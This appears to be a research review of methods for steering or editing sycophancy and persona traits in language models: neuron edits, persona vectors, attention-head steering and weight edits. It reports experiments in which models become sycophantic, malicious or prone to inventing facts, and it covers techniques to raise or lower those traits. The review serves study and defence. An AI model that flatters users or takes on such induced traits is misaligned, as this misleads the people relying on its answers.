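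Talkie has 40 layers of 13,696 neurons, about 548,000 in all, and Breen tested only some of them. For the first pass, Breen picked ten random neurons from each layer and pushed each one both ways, 800 pushes in total. Every neuron had the same chance of selection, so this pass could give a fair estimate for the whole model, but it was too small to compare layers. With 20 pushes per layer, a layer with Qwen's overall rate of 3.9 per cent would show no personas about 45 per cent of the time.

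A second pass concentrated on promising layers, mostly later ones. This is a sensible way to find striking replies, but it distorts the overall share of pushes that give a persona. Suppose a model has two layers of equal size, one where 10 per cent of pushes give a persona and one where 2 per cent do. The true rate is 6 per cent, but a sample with 900 pushes from the first layer and 100 from the second would contain 92 personas, or 9.2 per cent. Breen warns that the samples "do not establish population rates". A later search covered 5,984 more pushes and 813 pairs of neurons. An AI agent picked 42 of the resulting replies for being surprising, specific and readable, so those are even less representative.

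Even an exhaustive count for Talkie would not be comparable with Qwen's 3.9 per cent, because Talkie often answers "Who are you?" as a historical person or a member of some profession without any edit. A persona therefore does not show that the push had any effect. Fonseca Rivera's site, which has since added Talkie, therefore counts a reply as an ordinary person of the period as normal. Breen generated unpushed replies alongside each batch for comparison and tried selected neurons on two other prompts. Breen treats a surprising first-person sentence as a lead to follow up, not as proof that the model has a stable identity.

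## Steering the same traits through whole layers and attention heads

Researchers can also change a model's sycophancy or style by adding a steering vector to a whole layer or to the outputs of selected attention heads. Both methods change how sycophantic the model's replies are, but strong steering makes the text incoherent. In two models, steering only three heads kept the text more coherent than steering the whole layer. No published study appears to compare these methods with neuron edits on the same sycophancy test.

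### How to make a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a way to make a persona vector from a written description of a trait. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, Runjin Chen and other researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a trait's name and description to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude wrote 40 neutral questions and pairs of opposing system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). The model under study then answered each question ten times under each prompt.

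For sycophancy, one prompt tells the model to please the user even at the expense of accuracy, and its counterpart tells the model to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) list five such pairs in *Steering at the Source*. They report using half of the questions to make the vector and the other half to test it.

Like other steering vectors, the persona vector is a difference between two averages:

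v = mean(h, sycophantic replies) − mean(h, other replies)

Here h is the residual stream after a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of a reply. The subtraction removes what the two sets of replies share, such as their topics and language. If the averages are (5, 2) and (5, −1), then v is (0, 3). The researchers then add α × v to the stream as the model writes, using a negative α to reduce the trait.

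Adding the sycophancy vector made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user. GPT-4.1-mini scored how sycophantic the responses were, with sycophancy defined as excessive agreement, praise and validation. This is close to the everyday meaning of the word. Liu and colleagues' neuron experiments instead measured whether a model corrects false claims and stands by right answers, so a model could improve on one measure and not the other.

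### Steering during writing and during training

Anthropic tested the vectors on models that had picked up bad traits from further training. Models trained on maths problems with wrong answers, for example, became sycophantic and malicious and began to invent facts. Subtracting the matching persona vector while such a model generated text reduced the trait, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

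In the second remedy, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine, the researchers added the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removed it afterwards. Models trained this way acquired less of the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU.

Adding the vector during training works because training changes weights only as far as the examples require. Suppose the examples are easiest to imitate when the stream lies 3 units further along the sycophancy vector. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the model produces that shift itself. If the researchers add the 3 units during training, the model can fit the examples without that adjustment, and the stream returns to its old position once they stop. Subtracting 3 units after ordinary training also restores the average position, but it shifts every token, including those in replies where sycophancy was never an issue. This may be why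 it reduces general ability more.

Steering during training protects a model against new sycophancy but isn't designed to remove sycophancy the model already had, as the neuron edits in Qwen and Gemma were.

The vectors can also help choose training examples. Anthropic used them to rank real conversations, and training on the ones that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic models. Some of these conversations were requests for romantic role-play, which a language model had missed when asked to flag bad examples.

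### Vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, asked whether a vector that reduces sycophancy has to come from data about sycophancy. They tested vectors from a public library of roles. Each is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant. They compared these with a vector built for the purpose from about 2,000 questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer.

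The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Each question appeared with the answers in both orders, because Gemma strongly prefers whichever answer is labelled A. The main measure was the sycophancy logit:

log(probability of the user's answer) − log(probability of the other answer)

The researchers steered one middle layer in each model. Unsteered, Gemma 2 27B had an average logit of 1.01 and chose the user's answer 59.7 per cent of the time. Qwen 3 32B had an average logit of 3.00 and chose it 84 per cent of the time. The table shows how steering changed both figures, in logits and percentage points.

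| Vector | Gemma, logit | Gemma, choices | Qwen, logit | Qwen, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68 per cent of the purpose-built vector's reduction in the logit for Gemma and 98 per cent for Qwen. Measured by the models' actual choices, they achieved about 103 per cent of the reduction in Gemma but only 62 per cent in Qwen. The two measures can differ, as they do for the Judge vector, because steering can lower the logit without changing the model's choice. For example, cutting a 4-logit lead for the user's answer to 2 still leaves that answer ahead. Even with the Skeptic vector, Qwen sided with the user about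 66 per cent of the time.

Random vectors of the same length barely affected Gemma's logit. In Qwen they lowered it by an average of 0.76 at the roles' setting and 1.10 at the purpose-built vector's setting, so up to half of the effect there might come from disturbing the model in any direction. They changed Qwen's choices much less, by 1.6 and 5.3 points. The 18-point fall with the Skeptic vector is therefore more convincing than the fall in Qwen's logit, but the 4-point fall with the Judge vector is very weak evidence of an effect.

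A role's name does not reliably predict how steering towards it will affect sycophancy. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian made Gemma less sycophantic, but Kelkar and colleagues had to steer Qwen away from both to get the same result. Steering Gemma towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator hardly changed its sycophancy. The researchers also used questions about sycophancy to set the strength of each vector, so someone without such data could not expect a role taken straight from the library to work.

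They did test whether the steered Qwen model denied true statements, and Liu and colleagues reported no such test for doubled neurons. On eight true and eight false claims, the model gave the correct fact every time with the Skeptic and Judge vectors. With Devil's Advocate, three replies were too unclear to grade. The test is small, and a model that denied 30 per cent of true claims would still make no errors on eight of them about once in 17 tries. The AI reviewer that graded the replies was not blinded to which vector had produced each one. The study includes no test of general ability.

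The role vectors are nearly orthogonal to the purpose-built one, with absolute cosines below 0.17. In Gemma, the cosines for the three critical roles, including Skeptic, were zero or positive. The purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy, so steering towards Skeptic moved Gemma slightly towards sycophancy along that vector, or not at all, yet still made it less sycophantic. Evidently, several unrelated directions can lower the same score. Similarly, if editing some neurons reduces sycophancy, that doesn't prove sycophancy comes from those neurons.

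### Choosing heads from whole replies

Adding a vector to a whole layer changes the input to every later layer. Steering selected attention heads is meant to be more precise. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, when a model's correct answers were challenged, steering heads lowered the share it abandoned to 34.4 per cent in one comparison and 25.0 per cent in another. Steering the MLPs worked less well and was sometimes worse than no steering. The study attributes this to a difference between what a component represents and what it causes.

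Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose heads by their effect on a whole reply. This suits traits such as verse, which no single word reveals. They start with two prompts that differ only in the trait, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" followed by the same question, and record the model's reply to each. They then run the model on the prose prompt again, but replace one head's output with its value from the verse prompt. The head's score is

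log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

where both probabilities come from the model with the replaced head. The log probability of a reply is the sum over its tokens, so every word counts. Suppose that replacing head A gives −90 for the verse reply and −60 for the prose reply, while replacing head B gives −80 and −62. The scores are −30 and −18, so head B does more to make the verse likely. The model would still write prose in both cases, but only the ranking matters at this stage. A faster version estimates the scores of all heads at once from gradients and chose heads about equally well.

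The researchers rank the heads by their average score over 50 pairs of prompts. To steer the model, they take the difference between each top head's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt, multiply it by a strength, and add the result to that head's output. In the sycophancy prompts, a user presents a haiku and asks for a critique. The user loves the poem in one version and hates it in the other.

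A judge model counted a steered reply as a success only if it fully showed the trait, stayed on topic and was fluent. For sycophancy, the steered reply had to be clearly more critical of the haiku than the unsteered one. The table gives the success rate averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of them too weak or too strong to work.

| Model | Trait | Heads chosen by this method | Heads chosen by linear probes | Random heads |
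|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | Less sycophancy | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Less sycophancy | 70% | 64% | 53% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Less sycophancy | 79% | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Verse | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Verse | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Verse | 46% | 15% | 13% |

At the best settings, steering 1 to 6 per cent of the heads succeeded 100 per cent of the time for sycophancy, and steering 8 or 9 per cent succeeded 94 to 96 per cent of the time for verse. The choice of heads clearly matters for verse but much less for sycophancy, where steering a random 3 per cent could also succeed every time. The method of steering matters too. When the researchers overwrote each head's output with its average on verse prompts, heads chosen by probes did better than their own selection in Qwen and SOLAR.

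The haiku test is an odd measure of sycophancy. The vector moves the model from its state when the user loves the poem to its state when the user hates it. A model that criticises a poem because the user hates it defers to the user as much as one that praises a poem because the user loves it. The steered model may therefore be no more independent, and may only behave as if the user thought less of the poem. In the published example, it complains that "the doctor speaks" disrupts the haiku's flow, a flaw it had not mentioned before.

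This may explain why the effect carried over poorly. On questions in which experts state opinions about language technology, steering succeeded only 10 to 30 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards verse worked better, succeeding 20 to 80 per cent of the time on creative writing prompts from Reddit.

Precise steering did not protect general ability either. MMLU scores fell as the researchers steered more heads or steered them more strongly, and the methods that found the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to lower scores the most. Steering every head gently often worked as well on the original prompts and reduced MMLU scores only slightly, though its effects on fluency and relevance were less predictable. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that such simple traits may not require a careful choice of heads.

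### Three heads for persona and style

Izawa and colleagues found a much smaller set. They made persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist persona they call "loser", but not for truculence. They measured each vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP block, then compared its direction from layer to layer.

The direction in the residual stream changed abruptly after the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, then stayed nearly constant. When the researchers steered the output of one block at a time, steering those attention blocks strengthened the traits most, while steering the MLP blocks had little effect.

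To find the heads responsible, they split the attention block's persona vector V into the contributions of its heads, c₁ + c₂ + …, and scored each head by the dot product

sᵢ = cᵢ · V

The heads' scores add up to V · V, the vector's squared length, so each score can be read as a share of that total. If V is (3, 4) and three heads contribute (2, 3), (1, 1.5) and (0, −0.5), their scores are 18, 9 and −2, which add up to 25. The third head's negative score means that it works slightly against the trait.

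Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen and three in layer 14 of Llama had high scores for all the traits, and the researchers named them Style Modulation Heads. Hallucination in Qwen is a partial exception because steering it worked best through three heads in layer 19. The published head numbers need checking before reuse because the lists for Llama include both a head 0 and a head 32, though the layer has only 32 heads.

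Ablation supports the choice of heads. Izawa and colleagues instructed Qwen to adopt a persona and then zeroed its highest-scoring heads, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores remained stable. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. However, the test zeroed more than three heads, so it doesn't show that three alone control a model's persona.

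An attention head in Qwen2.5-7B produces 128 numbers for each token and a neuron produces one, so three heads produce as many numbers as 384 neurons. By this measure, steering three heads is a bigger intervention than Liu and colleagues' edits to ten or twenty neurons.

Two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, have similar heads, but these are spread over several layers, and neither model has a single layer where the persona clearly forms.

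### How much coherence the heads preserve

Izawa and colleagues had first shown that the usual method can badly damage text. They told Qwen to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items, and added the humour vector to the residual stream. At a strength of 1, the coherence score fell from 78 to 46 out of 100. At a strength of 2, it fell to 2.2, and the reply was mostly the words "like" and "no". For five of the six traits, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5 per cent, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. MMLU tests only whether the model picks the right option, so a good score doesn't show that its prose is readable.

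This result conflicts with Anthropic's finding that steering lowers MMLU scores. Anthropic was correcting models that had already learned bad traits, and may have steered them more strongly, so the two results are not directly comparable.

To compare places to steer, Izawa and colleagues measured how far each could change a trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. In the sycophancy tests, the vector worked against the model's instructions, which were to be accurate when the vector raised sycophancy and to flatter when it lowered it. Higher scores are better in every column.

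| Where the vector was added | Qwen, raising | Qwen, lowering | Llama, raising | Llama, lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 9.6 | 73.2 | 19.1 | 42.2 |
| Residual stream after attention | 19.9 | 83.8 | 17.9 | 52.6 |
| Output of the whole attention block | 24.5 | 80.6 | 13.0 | 58.2 |
| Three heads | 31.5 | 90.1 | 23.0 | 90.6 |

The scores for lowering sycophancy are presumably 100 minus the sycophancy that remained. If so, steering the three heads left about 9 points of sycophancy in Llama, compared with 58 for the usual method. The advantage is smaller for raising sycophancy, and in Llama it disappears under a more generous scoring formula, where steering the residual stream after attention did best.

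In *Steering at the Source*'s tests, the heads tolerate more steering, but coherence still collapses if the steering is strong enough. The paper's plain-language summary overstates this result by saying that the method perfectly preserves the model's ability to write clearly.

Steering the heads is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Each head's push passes through a fixed matrix and then joins the stream, so for Qwen the total change is

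α × (c₃ + c₅ + c₂₈)

This change arrives in the stream after attention, so the difference between the second and fourth rows of the table must come from the vector itself, not from where it acts. The vector measured in the residual stream includes every difference that earlier layers added, and Izawa and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to this extra material. If they are right, the heads are useful mainly for finding a cleaner vector.

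Another limitation is that the results for lowering sycophancy may not apply to a model that wasn't instructed to be sycophantic. This model's system prompt told it to be, and suppressing these heads' contribution may only weaken the effect of that instruction on later tokens. This would also explain why the same three heads mattered for personas as different as a comedian and a defeatist.

### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

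In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a steering vector to decide which heads and neurons to edit, then change the weights permanently, so the edited model runs on ordinary software and needs no intervention while it writes. They again take the difference between average activations, but separately for the output of every attention and MLP block, so each head or neuron has a vector v from its own block.

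A component turns an input h into an output Wh, where W is a matrix. For a head, W is its part of the attention block's output matrix. For a neuron, W is its output vector and h is its activation. The edit replaces W with

W + λ × v̂ × k̂ᵀ

which adds λ × (k̂ · h) × v̂ to the output. The researchers determine the three parts in turn:

1. v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so the edit can change the output only along the trait.
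2. k̂ is the vector Wᵀv scaled to length 1. It makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v, in either direction.
3. λ sets the size of the edit. It depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input.

The rule for the size is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

A component with |g| below ρα stays unchanged. Raising ρ makes all the edits smaller, and raising α raises the threshold, so fewer components change.

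A neuron's input is a single number, so k̂ is either 1 or −1, and the edit adds a multiple of v̂ to the neuron's output vector. In the following example, v̂ is (1, 0), all three neurons have positive average activations, and ρα and ρ(1 − α) are both 0.4.

| Neuron | Output vector | g | λ | Edited output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, supports the trait | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.5 | (1.1, 0.8) |
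| B, weakly related | (0.3, 0.95) | 0.3 | 0 | (0.3, 0.95) |
| C, opposes the trait | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.5 | (−0.1, 0.8) |

Amplifying neuron A would lengthen its whole output vector, including the part unrelated to the trait. Steer2Edit lengthens only the part along the trait direction v̂. As with amplification, the amount added is proportional to the neuron's activation, so at an activation of 3 the edit to neuron A adds 1.5 along v̂.

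The formula works less well for neurons whose activation is positive on many tokens and negative on many others. The size of the average activation doesn't affect g, but its sign determines whether the edit adds or subtracts v̂. If the average is barely above zero, the edit will push against the trait on every token where the activation is negative.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the edits gave a better trade-off than steering the model as it writes. They measured truthfulness by how often Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3-8B assigned a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one, and usefulness by average accuracy on school maths, programming and common-sense questions. At equal usefulness, Steer2Edit was 9.8 per cent better on truthfulness than the best of three steering methods. In two reasoning models, they tried to shorten the written reasoning without losing accuracy.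 Steer2Edit's advantage there was 12.2 per cent, while two methods that steer a single layer barely shortened the reasoning.

The best edits for truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while the best edits for reasoning length changed many neurons across many layers. The truthfulness result agrees with the other evidence that editing attention heads is a good way to steer how a model answers. It doesn't measure sycophancy, though, because no user was pressing the model to agree.

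Sun and colleagues' formulas work with any steering vector, so they would allow a direct comparison of heads and neurons. A researcher could use the same sycophancy vector to make two edited models, one with changes only to heads and the other with changes only to neurons. The researcher could then compare how often each model gives in to a user who is wrong when both models do equally well on the usefulness tests.

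## Whether a single neuron is a sound unit to edit

Editing one neuron works best if that neuron does one thing. Until recently, most interpretability researchers doubted that many neurons do only one thing. Several studies from 2026 indicate that people can describe most neurons in current models fairly well, at least when the neurons are strongly active, and that small groups of neurons affect what a model writes. There is much weaker evidence that an edit can change one trait without changing others.

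### Why researchers distrusted neurons

One reason to doubt that a single neuron is a sound unit to edit was that many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things, so editing one could change two behaviours at once. This problem looked severe in 2023. Cammarata recalls that in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

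The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. It could do this by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons, which is a direction in the space of their activations. A layer of 1,000 neurons can fit only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are active at once.

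Suppose two neurons store three concepts, in directions 120 degrees apart. (The overlaps in a real model would be much smaller.) The last two columns show how much of each concept remains along its own direction after an ablation.

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Left after ablating A | Left after ablating B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Legal text | −0.5 | 0.87 | 75% | 25% |
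| Recipes | −0.5 | −0.87 | 75% | 25% |

Ablating neuron A removes flattery, but it also removes a quarter of the signal for legal text and recipes. Any combination of multipliers on the two neurons that reduces the signal for legal text reduces the signal for recipes by the same amount.

A behaviour may also depend on many neurons that each contribute a little. If "Yes" leads "No" by 3 logits and 50 neurons each add 0.1 to that lead, ablating ten of them still leaves a lead of 2. Reversing the answer would require ablating more than 30, and each extra ablation has its own side effects.

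### From neurons to learned features, and partly back

Researchers turned to SAEs to give concepts such as legal text and recipes separate features. They also train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Both are trained approximations of the model, so researchers need evidence that the features match something in the model itself.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features correspond to single neurons, with input and output directions that both closely match the neuron's. In the late layers of Gemma models, such features made up 58 per cent of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83 per cent in the largest, but early layers had far fewer of them.

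The remaining features were less dependable. When the researchers trained small transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points, they counted close matches in another run for 94 per cent of the neuron-like features but only about 9 per cent of the others. Keeping only a layer's strongest neurons, with a small trained correction, preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the layer's output vector more closely.

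Learned features are still better than neurons for narrow targets. For 1,500 two-word phrases from web text, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself 76 per cent of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. A transcoder would probably work better for suppressing a stock compliment such as "great question".

Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations. When the gate is wide open, Swish(g · x) is close to g · x, so the activation is roughly

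(g · x) × (u · x) = ¼ × [((g + u) · x)² − ((g − u) · x)²]

A large positive activation therefore needs an input along g + u, and a large negative one needs an input along g − u. These directions are nearly at right angles, so unrelated inputs can trigger the two signs. Ablating or doubling the neuron changes both. To change only one, an experimenter could scale the activation only when it has that sign. No one appears to have tried this in the sycophancy or personality experiments.

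Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that neurons might be cleaner than researchers had thought. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and the space saved would probably not justify correcting for it. Even if this is right, a neuron writes into the residual stream, where its output vector overlaps slightly with many other directions. These overlaps hardly matter when an experimenter doubles an activation, but they could matter a lot when the added vector is as long as the residual stream vector itself.

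### Other causes of messy neurons

Cammarata took part in the early research that made superposition the standard explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, and now argues that this explanation was wrong for the image model in question, InceptionV1. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape that they share. In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, to be recovered by later layers. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination.

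Part of the disorder came from the model's architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller models had coarser neurons, with one for cars in general where a larger model had several for different kinds. If superposition were the cause of the disorder, the smaller models' neurons should instead have combined unrelated things.

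Weak tools also made some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One language-model neuron responds to text about the *Titanic* and to passages that looked unrelated. The next word in those passages was often "boat", which the tool did not detect because it used only the preceding words.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

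If this account is right, the side effects of an edit should fall mostly on related subjects. That is more reassuring for an edit aimed at the *Titanic* than for one aimed at sycophancy, because sycophancy is related to politeness, warmth and justified agreement, which an experimenter would usually want to keep.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how far the audit counts weak activations and on what qualifies as one thing. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right, because researchers can know what most parts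 of a model respond to without knowing how those parts together produce its behaviour. Most edits to sycophancy and personality change combinations of neurons, and Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations matter.

### How few neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues, a group at the company Goodfire that includes Cammarata, tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on every pass through the model, the cross-entropy loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2, the typical probability of the correct token fell from 0.135 to 0.128.

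This is encouraging for neuron edits, since a neuron's weak activations are the hardest to interpret and an ablation removes them along with the strong ones. If the weak activations do little, most of the edit's effect should come from the activations that people understand best. But the damage could be concentrated in a few tokens. The average loss would also rise by 2.9 per cent if the loss doubled on 2.9 per cent of typical tokens and stayed the same on the rest, and those tokens could include the few words with which a model gives in to a user.

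inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 models. Goodfire's test had left one part of each layer untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8.

Ordinary models, which have no router, need a larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. In ordinary Qwen3 models, the number rises from 31,000 to 187,000. Most experiments on sycophancy and personality used ordinary models, so Goodfire's figure is probably too optimistic for them. The counts show that a full explanation of one token could involve a very large number of neurons, but not that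 those neurons are hard to interpret.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire used.

### How much a description predicts

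Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

This test is fairly easy because it uses random text. For a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, most random passages have nothing to do with ships, and a passage about another shipwreck would be harder to judge. The same accuracy would also be less useful in a search for rare events. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time on both active and inactive passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

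In a stricter test, token-by-token estimates of a neuron's strong activations, based on its description, repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating it. In another, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions only summarised old examples. The researchers still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

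The descriptions seem to fit a neuron's strongest activations best. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judging by the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when judging by samples from the whole range. Doubling a neuron's activation also doubles its weaker, less predictable activity.

The results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. For sycophancy, the obvious addition would be conversations in which a user keeps insisting on something false.

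### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. They read output vectors with the J-lens, which builds on Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the procedure. The experimenter nudges the stream at one layer, records how the final layer's vector moves, and averages the response over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J for that layer. A neuron's output vector w then gives a score for every token:

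scores = U × J × w

where U contains the fixed vectors that the model uses to compute its logits. High scores mark the words that adding w tends to promote, including by way of later layers.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps. It is active when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative in both cases, so adding its output vector would presumably suppress the name.

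In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The 1 per cent figure is a limited guide to editing because it covers only concepts that a neuron adds at once. The John neuron adds one concept each time, but for two unrelated topics. Ablating it to stop the model from naming the password tool could also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. An edit can therefore affect unrelated topics even when a neuron's output has a single clear meaning.

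Shone and Dunlap's results also do not solve the problem of behaviours being spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although a researcher could make sense of them because they generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### Describing a neuron, changing a trait, and changing only that trait

Most of this evidence concerns whether people can describe a neuron. Editing a trait cleanly also requires a neuron that affects that trait and little else. A neuron can meet one of these conditions but not the others. Liu and colleagues' "language" neurons fitted a simple description, yet ablating them never changed the language of a reply. The neurons they scaled to make models correct false claims did have an effect, but ablating neurons from the same ranking also changed whether a model stood by its right answers.

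There is good evidence that small groups of neurons affect behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. When the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer. Shone and Dunlap's success in steering models with neurons is further evidence.

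An effect alone doesn't show that a neuron is a natural unit. A model has several hundred thousand neurons, and if their effects on an answer followed a bell curve, the largest would be more than four standard deviations above the average. A search that ranks neurons by effect would therefore find some influential ones even if their output vectors were random. Selecting neurons by description, on the other hand, can miss influential ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced distress in Gemma 3 27B to neurons connected with distress and apology, but they had Claude Haiku filter the candidates for those themes, so the result doesn't show how much of the distress came from the neurons that Haiku discarded.

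Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran the most direct test of whether neurons affect only one behaviour. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the neurons on at least half of its lists. Ablating a task's own circuit damaged that task far more than ablating another task's circuit. When they built circuits from whole MLP blocks and attention heads instead, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they estimated the effects.

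Neurons are thus the more precise unit, but they were also much less consistent across examples. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons on one example's list belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for blocks and heads. Most of the neurons that matter for one addition problem may not matter for the next. If sycophancy works the same way, a fixed list of neurons would miss most of those that contribute to it in any one conversation. The list would also depend on the method used to estimate effects, since only 16 per cent of the neurons identified by either of the two methods were identified by both.

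The six tasks have short, definite answers, and none measures tone or deference. Sparing the other five tasks is a weak test of whether an edit is selective, because a model does thousands of things. Models also did worse on maths problems after personality edits, which suggests that some neurons serve both personality and reasoning.

Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits overlapped when two tasks were closely related. Ma and colleagues' results fit this pattern for two related behaviours, giving in to pressure and accepting good evidence. Side effects of a sycophancy edit are therefore most likely to appear in the behaviours most closely related to sycophancy, and a test of arithmetic or general knowledge would miss them.

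## How reliable the control is

Neuron edits often change the trait they target, but few experiments check what else changes or whether the edit still works on new prompts. Neurons' output vectors work about as well as trained methods when added to the residual stream as steering vectors. However, in a comparison of 23 steering methods, no method that edits activations beat a good prompt when side effects were taken into account. Results at one steering strength also don't reliably predict results at another, since a single vector can produce four different behaviours at four strengths.

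### Five tests of an edit

Anyone who wants to turn a model's sycophancy up or down like a dial needs to know five things about the edit:

- Size of effect: how much the trait changes, compared with the unedited model and with an equally large edit to random neurons.
- Specificity: how much other traits change, especially closely related ones. For example, ablating top-ranked neurons in Qwen3.5-2B made it stand by its right answers but stopped it from correcting false claims.
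- Coherence: whether replies are still fluent, on topic and free of repetition.
- Preserved ability: whether the model is still as good at unrelated tasks, such as maths.
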